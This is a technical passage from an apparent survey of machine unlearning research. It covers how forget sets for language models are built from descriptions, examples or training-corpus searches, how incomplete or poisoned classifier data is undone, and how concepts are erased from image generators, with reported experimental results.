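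TOFU's invented authors come closest to obscure people, because a model is trained on them only in fine-tuning. Their memory graphs stayed small, at about 14 rounds of questions per author compared with 88 for RWKU's celebrities. In one author's profile, MAGE recovered the birthplace, birth year, genre, awards and books but missed the author's gender and the parents' jobs. With NPO, MAGE's forget quality was 0.10, above DirectQA's 0.05 but below the 0.17 for the benchmark's own forget set. Even this is an easy case, because the model had recently been trained on twenty questions and answers about each author.

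*From Domains to Instances* reports a related weakness when a model is asked to forget a whole subject. Llama 3 answered only 47 per cent of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning, and the forget set it wrote for that subject worked less well than the one written by experts. The paper attributes this to the model's patchy knowledge of the field.

Refusals leave a different gap in the forget set. A model trained to protect privacy will decline to list someone's phone number, so the number is left out, although the model might still produce it when completing a letterhead. BiForget's adversarial stage might elicit such a number, but BiForget tests that stage only on Harry Potter, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anyone who has the training text could find the number by searching it, whether or not the model produces the number.

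The requests were also very simple. In nearly all of these experiments the description was just a name, and MAGE's one-sentence version only specifies which person the name refers to. A real request often contains a limit, such as "forget how we dosed the infusion, but keep the warning about the heart." None of these experiments tried using such a limit, though someone could write it into a prompt for GPT-4o-mini or use it to remove triplets from a list.

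## Experiments that start from examples or from a search of the training text

When a request includes examples of the unwanted material, the developer doesn't have to generate them from the concept's name. The examples rarely cover the whole concept, so the request succeeds only if unlearning them also makes the model forget the rest. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, because researchers can control exactly how much of a concept the algorithm sees.

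### A few crossed sevens

In *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022) imagine a training set in which hundreds of 7s written with a bar through the stem are mislabelled as 2. The person who notices the mistake can supply only a few of the images. Retraining without those few may change nothing, since hundreds of others are still mislabelled.

This is few-shot unlearning, which Triantafillou and colleagues treat as concept removal with a forget set that is tiny compared with the concept. Yoon, Nam and colleagues' method needs only the trained model and the examples:

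1. An image generator learns to produce pictures that the model classifies confidently, including some whose activations resemble those of the examples. These pictures stand in for the training data.
2. A filter separates the pictures whose activations are close to the examples from all the others.
3. The model trains further on both groups, with new labels for the pictures that resemble the examples.

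The right labels depend on what the requester wants, and the examples don't show that. The requester might want the model to classify a crossed seven as 7, to stop classifying it as 2, or to favor no label for it.

This choice mattered far more than the number of examples. The model initially read none of the crossed sevens correctly. After the method was given 3 per cent of them and the instruction "not a 2", the model read 99.7 per cent of crossed sevens correctly, and its accuracy on the other digits stayed above 99 per cent. A version that scrambled the model's response to crossed sevens and then left them out of the training reached only 5.6 per cent. With all the crossed sevens as examples, the first version reached 100 per cent and the second 7 per cent.

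In another test the labels were correct, and the task was to forget crossed sevens but keep ordinary ones. The original model recognised 98.5 per cent of the crossed sevens. A model retrained without any of them still recognised 74.5 per cent, because a crossed seven looks much like a plain one. The "not a 7" version recognised 2 per cent when given all the examples and 11.7 per cent when given only 3 per cent of them, while accuracy on everything else was about 98 per cent. Forgetting so much more than the retrained model is an error under most definitions of unlearning, but it is probably what the requester wanted.

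A version meant for privacy trained the model to respond to crossed sevens as an untrained network would. With 3 per cent of the examples, it cut the success rate of a membership inference attack on the crossed sevens from 100 to 32.5 per cent. But the forgotten images then produced unusually small activations near the end of the network, and Yoon, Nam and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for images with this property.

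Crossed sevens are an easy concept because they all look alike. Three per cent of the examples was again enough to make the model forget trucks in small colour photographs, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 92.7 per cent to between 86 and 90 per cent.

### Subtracting what the examples taught

Task vectors are a simpler way to use examples. The idea comes from Ilharco and colleagues' *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour, which makes the behaviour stronger. The difference between the new weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and the original weights $\theta$ is the task vector, and the developer subtracts it from the original:

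$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta).$$

If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and $\lambda = 1$, the new weight is 0.47. Eldan and Russinovich did something similar with the Harry Potter novels, but subtracted predictions instead of weights.

The difference is meant to capture the behaviour in general and not just the examples, but it also captures whatever else the examples have in common. Fine-tuning on the pharmacist's sixty answers about the migraine infusion would teach the copy to write like a pharmacist, so subtracting the difference could make the model worse at that too.

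### When part of the list is missing

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) systematically tested incomplete forget sets. In corrective unlearning, a developer discovers after training that some of the data was wrong or tampered with. The developer wants to undo all the effects of the bad data but can identify only a fraction of it.

They corrupted the training images of a classifier in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to the corner of 500 images, 1 per cent of the total, and relabelled them all as the same class. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They then gave each unlearning algorithm a random sample of 10 to 100 per cent of the corrupted images, and measured how many new images from the affected groups the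 model classified correctly.

In the poisoning test, retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the developer had found at least 80 per cent of the poisoned images. Even then, 100 poisoned images remained among 50,000, and further tests showed that this was enough to teach a model the trick. Algorithms that approximate retraining failed for the same reason. In the confusion test, retraining worked steadily better as the developer identified more images.

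*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the 80 per cent figure as a general rule, saying that existing methods degrade rapidly below it. The figure describes only poisoning, and even there Goel and colleagues found an exception, selective synaptic dampening. This method estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set compared with the retained data, and shrinks the weights with a high ratio. It removed the poison when the developer had found only 10 per cent of the poisoned images. However, it did not work on the cats and dogs, and in the poisoning test it lowered accuracy on unrelated images by about 9 points in one of the two main datasets and about 3 in the other.

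The ratios may explain this. With poisoning, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, so there was a small part of the network to shrink, whereas no ratio reached 200 with the swapped labels.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains these results by adding a property called regularity, which is how much the unwanted examples resemble one another. Random labelling errors have low regularity, cats and dogs with swapped labels are in between, and images with the same patch have high regularity. When a developer misses some of the unwanted examples, the model relearns only those examples if they are random errors, but if they are patched images, it relearns the rule and applies it to every image with a patch.

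Regularity also affects methods that don't train on the remaining data. Gradient ascent worked better on regular examples than on random ones, probably because the information about random errors is spread over more of the network. Each earlier method worked for some combinations of regularity and completeness and failed badly for others.

Schoepf and colleagues designed their own method, REM, expecting the model to relearn some of the corruption from the remaining data. REM adds new neurons to the network, removes what corruption it can from the old ones without using the remaining data, and then trains the network so that any returning corruption ends up in the new neurons. Switching off the new neurons removes that corruption. In tests with 10 to 100 per cent of the corrupted data identified, REM was the only method that performed well at every level of regularity.

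Concepts usually have high regularity. Articles about the hospital's infusion mostly repeat the same advice, so an incomplete list of examples may be enough to find it in the model. For the same reason, a few missed documents could teach the advice again if the hospital trains the model on its remaining guidelines as a retain set and three of them still recommend the infusion. The experiments can't show how many documents it would take, because a model learns a white patch much more easily than a treatment.

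### The same examples for different requests

Two people can submit the same examples but want the model to forget different concepts. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that each have a narrow label, such as "boy" or "girl", and a broad one, such as "people". The forget set always contains the boys and girls, but the request may be to forget only them or to forget people in general, and the model may have learned either the narrow labels or the broad ones.

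| Request | Model trained on narrow labels | Model trained on broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forget boys and girls | Standard methods come close to retraining | Other people are forgotten as well |
| Forget people | Many other people remain | Some other people remain, but gradient ascent does better |

The difference arises because the broad labels teach a model to represent all people in much the same way. An update aimed at the boys therefore also affects the men, which helps with one request and harms the other. Zhu, Han and colleagues found that the closer an image's features were to those of the forget set, the more its loss changed during gradient ascent.

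Their method, TARF, uses this to find the rest of the concept. It starts with gradient ascent on the boys and girls and records how much the loss on each of the other training images changes:

$$I(x, y) = |\ell(f_\theta(x), y) - \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x), y)|.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the original model, $f_{\theta_t}$ is the partly unlearned one, and $\ell$ is the loss. Images whose loss changes by more than a threshold probably belong to the concept, so the method leaves them out of the retain set. It then trains on the retain set while gradually reducing the gradient ascent to zero, and ends with ordinary training on that set. The ICLR 2026 version reports that TARF was effective in all these settings.

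When the model has learned narrow labels and the request is to forget people, TARF assumes that someone has specified how many other classes belong to the concept. A real request made only through examples wouldn't include that hint. A short description such as "forget people" would help, because the photographs alone leave it unclear how broad the concept is. TARF also needs the labelled training data, so it can't replace retrieval or generation when nobody has access to that data.

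### Damaged and rewritten examples

Examples can also be incomplete because words are missing from each document, even when no documents are missing from the set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* by hiding random words in the forget set. They also tested versions that the target model had paraphrased, and versions that a model had rewritten with a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that identifies the text as machine-made.

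Forgetting barely changed. With RMU on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions was 63.9 per cent before unlearning, and fell to these levels:

| Forget set | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30 per cent of tokens hidden | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Paraphrase | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Paraphrase with a moderate watermark | 31.3 or 32.2 | 56.9 or 56.8 |

The two figures in the last row are for different watermarking methods. Hiding more than about 30 per cent of the tokens made the forgetting noticeably weaker. So did a watermark strong enough to garble the text, which left accuracy at 37.6. The models trained on the altered texts got mostly the same questions wrong as the model trained on the originals, with an overlap of more than 93 per cent.

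Wang and colleagues think this is because the important terms remain in the text. They had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity and found that unlearning with those words alone worked about as well as with the full text. This helps people who submit examples, since the pharmacist's paraphrases, for instance, may work as well as the articles they are based on.

The Harry Potter results are less reassuring. NPO removed nearly all the knowledge of the books with every version of the forget set, but the score on material to be kept fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with the original text and to 50.7 with the paraphrased version. Unlearning also removed very little of the privacy leakage, although Wang and colleagues report strong suppression. The leakage score, which should be near zero, was −57.5 before unlearning, −42.1 with the original text and −53.4 with the paraphrase.

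These results are consistent with the corrective experiments, because a biology paper with a third of its words hidden still covers its subject, while a missing paper may be the only one that covers a certain virus. So the variety of the examples probably matters more than their exact wording.

### The footprint of a song

When a requester names a song or a book, the developer can easily obtain its text, but that doesn't identify the training text the model learned it from. Jha and colleagues built a benchmark, CleanSlate, to test how well a developer can turn such a request into a forget set. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025, and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg. The aim is narrower than in concept unlearning, because the model should stop reproducing the words but still answer questions about the work, such as where the Dursleys make Harry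 Potter sleep.

Jha and colleagues found the text of *Never Gonna Give You Up* on lyrics sites, and also in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming answer that used it as filler, a sandwich review and a website of chat-up lines. They measured coverage, the share of a work's words that lie in a run of at least $N$ words that also appears in the corpus. In one collection used to train the Olmo models, the song's coverage was 94.2 per cent for runs of at least five words and 56.4 per cent for runs of at least 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents.

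New songs spread quickly. Morgan Wallen's *Smile* came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in runs of at least 50 words, some of which appeared more than 10,000 times.

A song's words can also be in the corpus before the song exists. The Weeknd's *Red Terror* quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20 per cent of the song matched, in runs of seven words, a corpus older than the recording. A model may also be able to continue a song that wasn't in its training data. The Weeknd's *Drive* came out after two of the models were trained, but both gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus because the prompt already contained nearly the same lines, an effect that deleting training data could not prevent.

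These figures understate the footprint because a change in punctuation or capitalization prevents an exact match. They also don't show which documents the model learned the words from. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models completed passages word for word even after researchers had removed every exact match from the training data.

### Measuring whether a model can recite

CleanSlate slides a window along each work, ten characters at a time. The first 100 characters of the window are the prompt $x$, and the next 100 are the continuation $z$. The probability that the model produces exactly this continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

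$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}).$$

A window is extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, which means the model would produce the exact text at least about once in a thousand attempts. If 100 characters make about 25 tokens, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 0.76 on average to reach that threshold.

A work qualifies for a request if at least 5 per cent of its windows are extractable, so the list of works differs between models. A request normally covers 50 works. For Llama 3.1 8B, the requested works had 8,513 windows, of which 599 were extractable. Unlearning should make those 599 unextractable without affecting the 11,130 extractable windows in songs and books outside the request.

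To check that the model still knew the works, Jha and colleagues had another language model write 12,088 questions about details in them. They also ran six general tests, covering subjects such as maths and code.

### Searching for the forget set

They tried two kinds of search. BM25, a standard ranking method for search engines, finds passages that share words with the query and gives more weight to rare words. An exact-match search, based on a tool called Infini-gram mini, finds the longest stretches of the work that appear word for word in the corpus. In both cases, a program then cut the passages into windows the same size as the test windows, with at most 128 per work.

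Cost limited even this search. The larger of the two collections was about 11 per cent of the text in Olmo's main training mix. The Gemma, Llama, Nemotron and Qwen models were trained on other text, so for them the search covered only a substitute for their training data.

The experiments used SimNPO for unlearning, a simplified form of NPO that drops the comparison with a frozen copy of the model and averages the loss over the length of the answer. The table gives the percentage reduction in extractable windows when BM25 searched the larger collection. It also gives results for an "evaluation-aware" forget set, which skips the search and uses the text of the requested works.

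| Model | BM25: requested | BM25: other works | Exact text: requested | Exact text: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.3 | 38.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 43.1 | 30.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 51.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron 9B | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6 | 2.1 | 100.0 | 82.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.0 | 2.9 | 100.0 | 72.2 |
| Average | 21.4 | 23.4 | 99.4 | 86.3 |

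With BM25, the models lost slightly more of the works they should have kept than of the works they should have forgotten. Only Olmo 3 32B clearly lost more of the works it was asked to forget. Exact-match search gave almost the same averages, 21.6 and 26.2 per cent. Searching the model's real training text did not guarantee forgetting, since the smaller Olmo model hardly changed.

The abstract for the ICML conference says that searches like these often produce forget sets that lead to weak suppression. The full paper shows that the search isn't the only cause. Jha and colleagues gave the same BM25 forget sets to two other algorithms, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own original predictions, except that it sharply lowers the score of the correct next token. The averages for three of the models were:

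| Forget set and algorithm | Requested works | Other works | General tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| BM25, UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| BM25, RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Exact text, SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Exact text, UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| Exact text, RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

So the text BM25 found was enough for UNDIAL to suppress almost everything in the request. The settings may explain some of the difference. SimNPO went through the forget set once, with the forget loss weighted an eighth as much as the retain loss, while the other algorithms went through it twice with equal weights. But the loss functions have different scales, so we can't tell from the weights alone which update was stronger.

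The forget sets also differed in size. For Llama, the exact text gave 8,513 windows and BM25 gave 2,901, so the exact text led to about three times as many updates. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a BM25 search of the other collection found 6,350 windows and reduced Llama's recitation of the requested works by only 16.7 per cent.

### Why the exact words were not enough

The evaluation-aware forget set contains every window that the test will use. It removes any doubt about whether the search found the right text, though it isn't a practical method. Unlearning with this set suppressed nearly everything, which suggests that poor searching wasn't the main problem. If it had been, this set should have suppressed only the requested works.

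It also damaged knowledge about the works. With SimNPO, Qwen3's accuracy on the questions about songs and books fell from 34.7 to 12.8 per cent. Llama lost 37.6 points on a test of difficult reasoning. UNDIAL avoided most of this damage to general abilities but suppressed just as many of the other works.

Jha and colleagues suggest that the works share support in the training data. Songs reuse idioms and stock phrases, so making one chorus less likely may make others less likely too. With the exact text and SimNPO, the models lost 99.5 per cent of their extractable windows in other songs but 66.9 per cent in other books, which fits this explanation.

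Shared phrases probably don't explain all of this loss. A model that loses every extractable window in thousands of other songs may have learned something broader, such as not to continue lyrics. The training didn't discourage that, because the retain set was always the same 1,646 Wikipedia passages, which could teach the model to keep writing encyclopaedia text but not to keep reciting other songs. RMU's original experiments on biosecurity had a similar weakness.

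The measure also exaggerates small changes. Suppose a model gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 0.80. The whole continuation then has a probability of about 0.004, and the window is extractable. If each token's probability falls to 0.74, the probability of the continuation falls to about 0.0005, and the window no longer counts. A slight general drop in token probabilities can therefore remove many windows that were near the threshold, although it can't easily explain the loss of passages that the model had memorized almost perfectly.

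An obvious next experiment is to add other songs to the retain set. Jha and colleagues kept it fixed so that any difference between runs with the same algorithm would come from the forget set. That was sensible for comparing searches, but their results therefore show how badly selecting the forget set works on its own, not how much a better retain set would help. The corrective experiments suggest some caution here too, because training on retained songs that quote the requested one or share its chorus could bring back the words that the model was supposed to forget.

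## Experiments on image generators: erasing what a prompt names

An artist can't list every picture an image generator learned their style from, but they can supply their name, which people type to get that style. A developer can run the model with and without the name in the prompt, and the difference between the two predictions shows what the name adds. The developer can then train the model to reverse that difference, without collecting a forget set.

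Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often 50 of them. At step $t$, a neural network takes the noisy picture $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ and predicts the noise, $\epsilon(x_t, c, t)$. The program subtracts part of this prediction and moves on to the next step. The network can also make a prediction with an empty prompt, $\epsilon(x_t, t)$. To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

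$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

### Reversing the pull of a name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, changed the sign of the second term and used the result as a training target. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), keeps a frozen copy of the model and fine-tunes another. Write $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ for the frozen copy's prediction with an empty prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{name}}$ for its prediction with the concept's name. When the prompt is the name, the fine-tuned model learns to predict

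$$\epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}).$$

The term in brackets is the change that the name makes to the prediction, and $\eta$ sets how far the new model moves in the opposite direction. Suppose that for one number in the picture, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". If $\eta = 1$, the new model learns to predict −0.1 when the prompt says "Van Gogh". The model being trained generates the half-finished pictures it needs from the name, so the method needs no image dataset, and training takes only 1,000 updates. ELM later applied much the same idea to predicting the next word of a text.

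The scope of the erasure depends on which weights are trained. Training only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network (ESD-x), removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. Training the other layers (ESD-u) removes it whatever the prompt contains, but also partly erases other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images even when users haven't asked for it.

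To test the erasure of artists' styles, 13 people looked at five real works by an artist and one further image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists. After ESD-x erased the artist, the model's imitations averaged 1.12. Two methods that steer the model during image generation, without changing its weights, averaged 2.00 and 2.22.

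On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, the original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the ESD-u model, fine-tuned from a single word, produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained on data filtered to remove explicit images, produced 417. It is roughly equivalent to a reference model retrained without the concept, so in this test fine-tuning suppressed exposed body parts more than retraining did.

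Objects were harder to erase. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, an image classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent on the erased object and from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent on the other nine. For churches, it fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent, because the model sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. Raising $\eta$ made erasure more thorough but did more damage to other objects. In the nudity test, $\eta = 1$ removed 83 per cent of nudity cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7 per cent, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92 per cent and reduced accuracy by 34 per cent.

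### One network for many names

ESD needs a separate training run for each concept. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a hypernetwork, a small network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the prompt's text embedding (768 numbers from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common form) and produces a low-rank adapter for the image generator. If the prompt names something on the forget list, the adapter steers the image away from it. For any other prompt, the adapter should be close to zero, so the generator works as before.

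The target resembles ESD's, with a stand-in concept $c_m$ replacing the empty prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(x_t, c_m, t) - \gamma\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, c_m, t)].$$

For example, the stand-in for each celebrity was "a man" or "a woman". Ordinarily, a hypernetwork would learn from finished adapters, but making those would take all the separate training runs that the method is supposed to avoid. So the hypernetwork learns to predict how an adapter would change during training. If $H(c, s)$ is the adapter for concept $c$ after $s$ steps, the loss compares the predicted change with the change that one real step would make:

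$$\left\|\,[H(c, s+1) - H(c, s)] + \rho\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\,\right\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the adapted model is from the target, and $\rho$ is the step size. A second loss keeps the adapter at zero for concepts the model should retain.

Wójcik and colleagues erased three kinds of object, with a separate hypernetwork for each. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier assigned to the named class, averaged over the three. MACE, another method that uses low-rank adapters, was the strongest competitor:

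| Model | Erased object | Synonyms for it | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1 | 84.9 | 98.7 |
| ESD-u | 13.0 | 14.2 | 88.7 |
| MACE | 9.1 | 12.0 | 96.7 |
| UnHype | 6.6 | 7.7 | 96.2 |

The UnHype paper presents the synonym column as evidence that the method generalises to words it wasn't trained on. That is doubtful for aeroplanes, because the test synonyms the paper mentions ("aircraft", "plane" and "jet") are all in its list of training targets.

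The advantage of a hypernetwork is clearer with many concepts. A single hypernetwork erased 100 celebrities, leaving them recognisable in 0.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 3.5 per cent for MACE. Another 100 celebrities, whom the model was supposed to keep, remained recognisable in 86 per cent of pictures, compared with 82 per cent for MACE. Training took about two and a half hours for either one concept or a hundred, while ESD takes about 41 minutes per concept. In the nudity test, detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 8. Image quality improved slightly, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) falling from 14.10 to 13.45.

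Every experiment used a forget list fixed before training, and the hypernetwork learned to do nothing for concepts outside it, although the paper describes it as able to produce an adapter for any concept on the fly. If a celebrity who isn't on the list asks to be erased, the developer probably has to train the hypernetwork again. Like any detachable adapter, the hypernetwork also leaves the original weights unchanged, so it works somewhat like a prompt filter.

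Reading the prompt also causes mistakes. The hypernetwork for nudity altered pictures of nude-coloured lipstick, naked mole rats and medical anatomy textbooks. In a test with groups of similar things, the method erased golden retrievers and Labradors and left German shepherds and pugs intact, but it also cut recognition of Chesapeake Bay retrievers from 93 to 16 per cent.

The choice of stand-in also affects related concepts. When Wójcik and colleagues used an empty prompt as the stand-in for a chainsaw, hand saws and power drills lost their shape as well, but they stayed intact with a suitable stand-in. For cat breeds, using "cat" spread the suppression to every breed, so they used "animal" instead. Asking a model to forget a concept therefore also means asking for a replacement, even if the request doesn't specify one.

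### Choosing the whole distribution

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, avoid having to choose a replacement. They look for the model that stays closest to the original, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, while keeping the average amount of the unwanted concept in its pictures below a limit. For a prompt $y$ and a picture $x$, the solution is

$$p^*(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x \mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)}.$$

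$E(x)$ measures how strongly the picture shows the concept, $\beta$ sets the penalty, and $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that for "a yellow animal" the original model draws Pikachu 20 per cent of the time, a lion 60 per cent and a duck 20 per cent. If the penalty cuts Pikachu's weight to a hundredth of its original value, the new shares are about 0.2, 75 and 25 per cent. Lions are still three times as common as ducks, and the method doesn't require anyone to choose a replacement for Pikachu.

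In practice, $E$ comes from CLIP, which scores each picture's similarity to a short description such as "a photo of Pikachu". Pictures that score below a threshold get no penalty. With the threshold for characters at 0.22 and the strongest penalty that George and colleagues tried, a picture scoring 0.25 keeps about 17 per cent of its original weight and one scoring 0.30 keeps 0.2 per cent. Without the threshold, the model forgot Pikachu completely, but accuracy on related characters fell to 8 per cent, because almost any cartoon animal looks a little like Pikachu.

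Training adjusts a low-rank adapter so that the model generates each picture with a frequency proportional to its weight. When George and colleagues instead trained the model only to maximize the score, it still forgot Pikachu, but it produced only a few safe pictures, and its accuracy on unrelated prompts was 33 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for TILDE.

The experiments compared TILDE with ten other methods on objects, characters and artistic styles, and a separate vision-language model judged the pictures. "Forgotten" is the percentage of pictures without the target, and "related" is accuracy on similar concepts. CA trains the model to draw a chosen substitute, UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a formula, and DUO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images.

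| Method | Objects: forgotten | Objects: related | Styles: forgotten | Styles: related | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77 | 58 | 70 | 71 | 9.5 |
| UCE | 62 | 87 | 29 | 93 | 14.8 |
| CA | 61 | 91 | 86 | 72 | 7.3 |
| DUO | 91 | 76 | 56 | 49 | 9.0 |
| MACE | 44 | 79 | 100 | 3 | 181.1 |
| TILDE | 97 | 72 | 88 | 76 | 9.6 |

TILDE is the only method that did well in every category, though older methods came close, DUO on objects and CA on styles and characters. TILDE is also slow, taking three to five hours per concept. MACE kept 82 per cent of other celebrities recognisable in the UnHype paper, but its accuracy on related characters was 17 per cent here. As with the textbook forget sets for language models, the ranking of methods depends a lot on who runs them and what they are tested on.

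George and colleagues also measured each unlearned model's distance from a retrained reference, and TILDE scored 130 and UCE 138 (lower is better). To build the reference for Van Gogh, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a collection of stylised images with the Van Gogh ones left out. But Stable Diffusion had already learned to imitate Van Gogh in its original training. The reference therefore still contains the concept, so a low distance from it is weak evidence of concept unlearning.

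### Forgetting one thing in a picture

A photograph of a turtle beside a pond also teaches a model about ponds. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, try to make CLIP itself, which recognises pictures but doesn't draw them, forget the turtle and keep the pond. They start from example images. A language model that can process images lists the things in them, and this becomes a vocabulary of several hundred concepts. The method then writes each image's embedding $\mathbf{z}$ as a sum of a few of those concepts, by finding non-negative weights $\mathbf{w}$ that minimise

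$$\|C\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{w}\|_1,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the concepts' text embeddings and the second term keeps most weights at zero. The result for the photograph might be 0.5 turtle, 0.3 pond and 0.1 grass. Setting the turtle's weight and those of its synonyms to zero gives a target for what the model should still see. Fine-tuning moves the image towards that target, separates the turtle from the rest of the representation, and preserves performance on a retain set.

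On one version of CLIP, accuracy on box turtles fell from 68 to 1.2 per cent, while accuracy on the retained classes rose from 48.7 to 50.7. One earlier method removed the turtle completely but reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 44.7. Another preserved that accuracy but left the model still recognising 37 per cent of the turtles. For aeroplanes in small photographs, accuracy fell from 54.1 to 1.2 per cent. With the forgetting loss alone, accuracy on the other classes dropped from 66.6 to 40.5. Adding the target for the rest of the image raised it to 55.9, and also adding the retain set raised it to 74.6.

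These accuracy tests give each image a single label, so they show that the model still recognises other classes, but not whether it still recognises the pond behind the turtle. The evidence that it does is a handful of example images.

### What a missing picture shows

Anyone can look at the result of an image experiment, which is an advantage over experiments on text. If a model draws a field when asked for a church, it has stopped drawing churches for that prompt. But as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a model also draws a good picture from a random string of letters, so the missing church may only mean that the word "church" no longer prompts the model to draw one.

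They distinguish avoidance, in which the model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, in which it becomes unlikely to draw the concept at all. To tell the two apart, they searched for an artificial word embedding that would bring the concept back, and had the edited model finish pictures that the original model had started. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept, averaged over 13 concepts. STEREO searches during training for prompts that bring the concept back, and trains the model against them.

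| Method | Prompt with the name | Optimised embedding | Finishing a picture (10 of 50 steps done) | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All five methods look successful when the prompt names the concept, but UCE and ESD-x mostly fail when given an optimised embedding. The 2023 ESD paper had stated that users couldn't get round the erasure even with access to the weights, and two of its four authors also co-wrote the later paper. The most robust methods did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Having the edited model finish a picture that the original model started is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than a new wording would be, because the unfinished picture may already contain the outline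 of a church.

This weakness matters because many existing methods, as *VisualErase* (2026) describes them, rely on the prompt and redirect the model towards other concepts when the prompt relates to the target. For the artist, ESD-x would stop "in the style of" followed by their name from producing the style, but a user who describes the brushwork and colours without the name might still get it.

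The experiments also cover only concrete visual concepts. Lu and colleagues tested ten objects and three styles, and left out verbs, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence. George and colleagues expect that ambiguous or compound concepts would need a better scorer than CLIP. Even with styles, it is unclear how much a model should forget. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets Van Gogh should also forget the related style of Edvard Munch, and current methods don't give developers enough control to implement either choice.

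### Whether this works for text

A language model has no input reserved for the concept's name. If a patient asks the hospital's assistant what to do about severe migraine, the assistant can recommend the withdrawn infusion even though nobody mentioned it. Chatbots also process the prompt and the answer in the same layers, so a developer can't do what ESD-x does and update only the weights that process the prompt.

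The nudity experiments are a closer match, because many of their prompts didn't ask for nudity. ESD-u still removed most of it, which suggests that a name can be enough to define the target even when the prompts don't include it. However, ESD-u had to change the layers that all pictures share, and it interfered more with other styles than ESD-x did. Text is also harder because only a few words in a paragraph about the infusion give the dose, while every part of a Van Gogh imitation shows the style. ELM can pick out those words, but only from passages on the subject.

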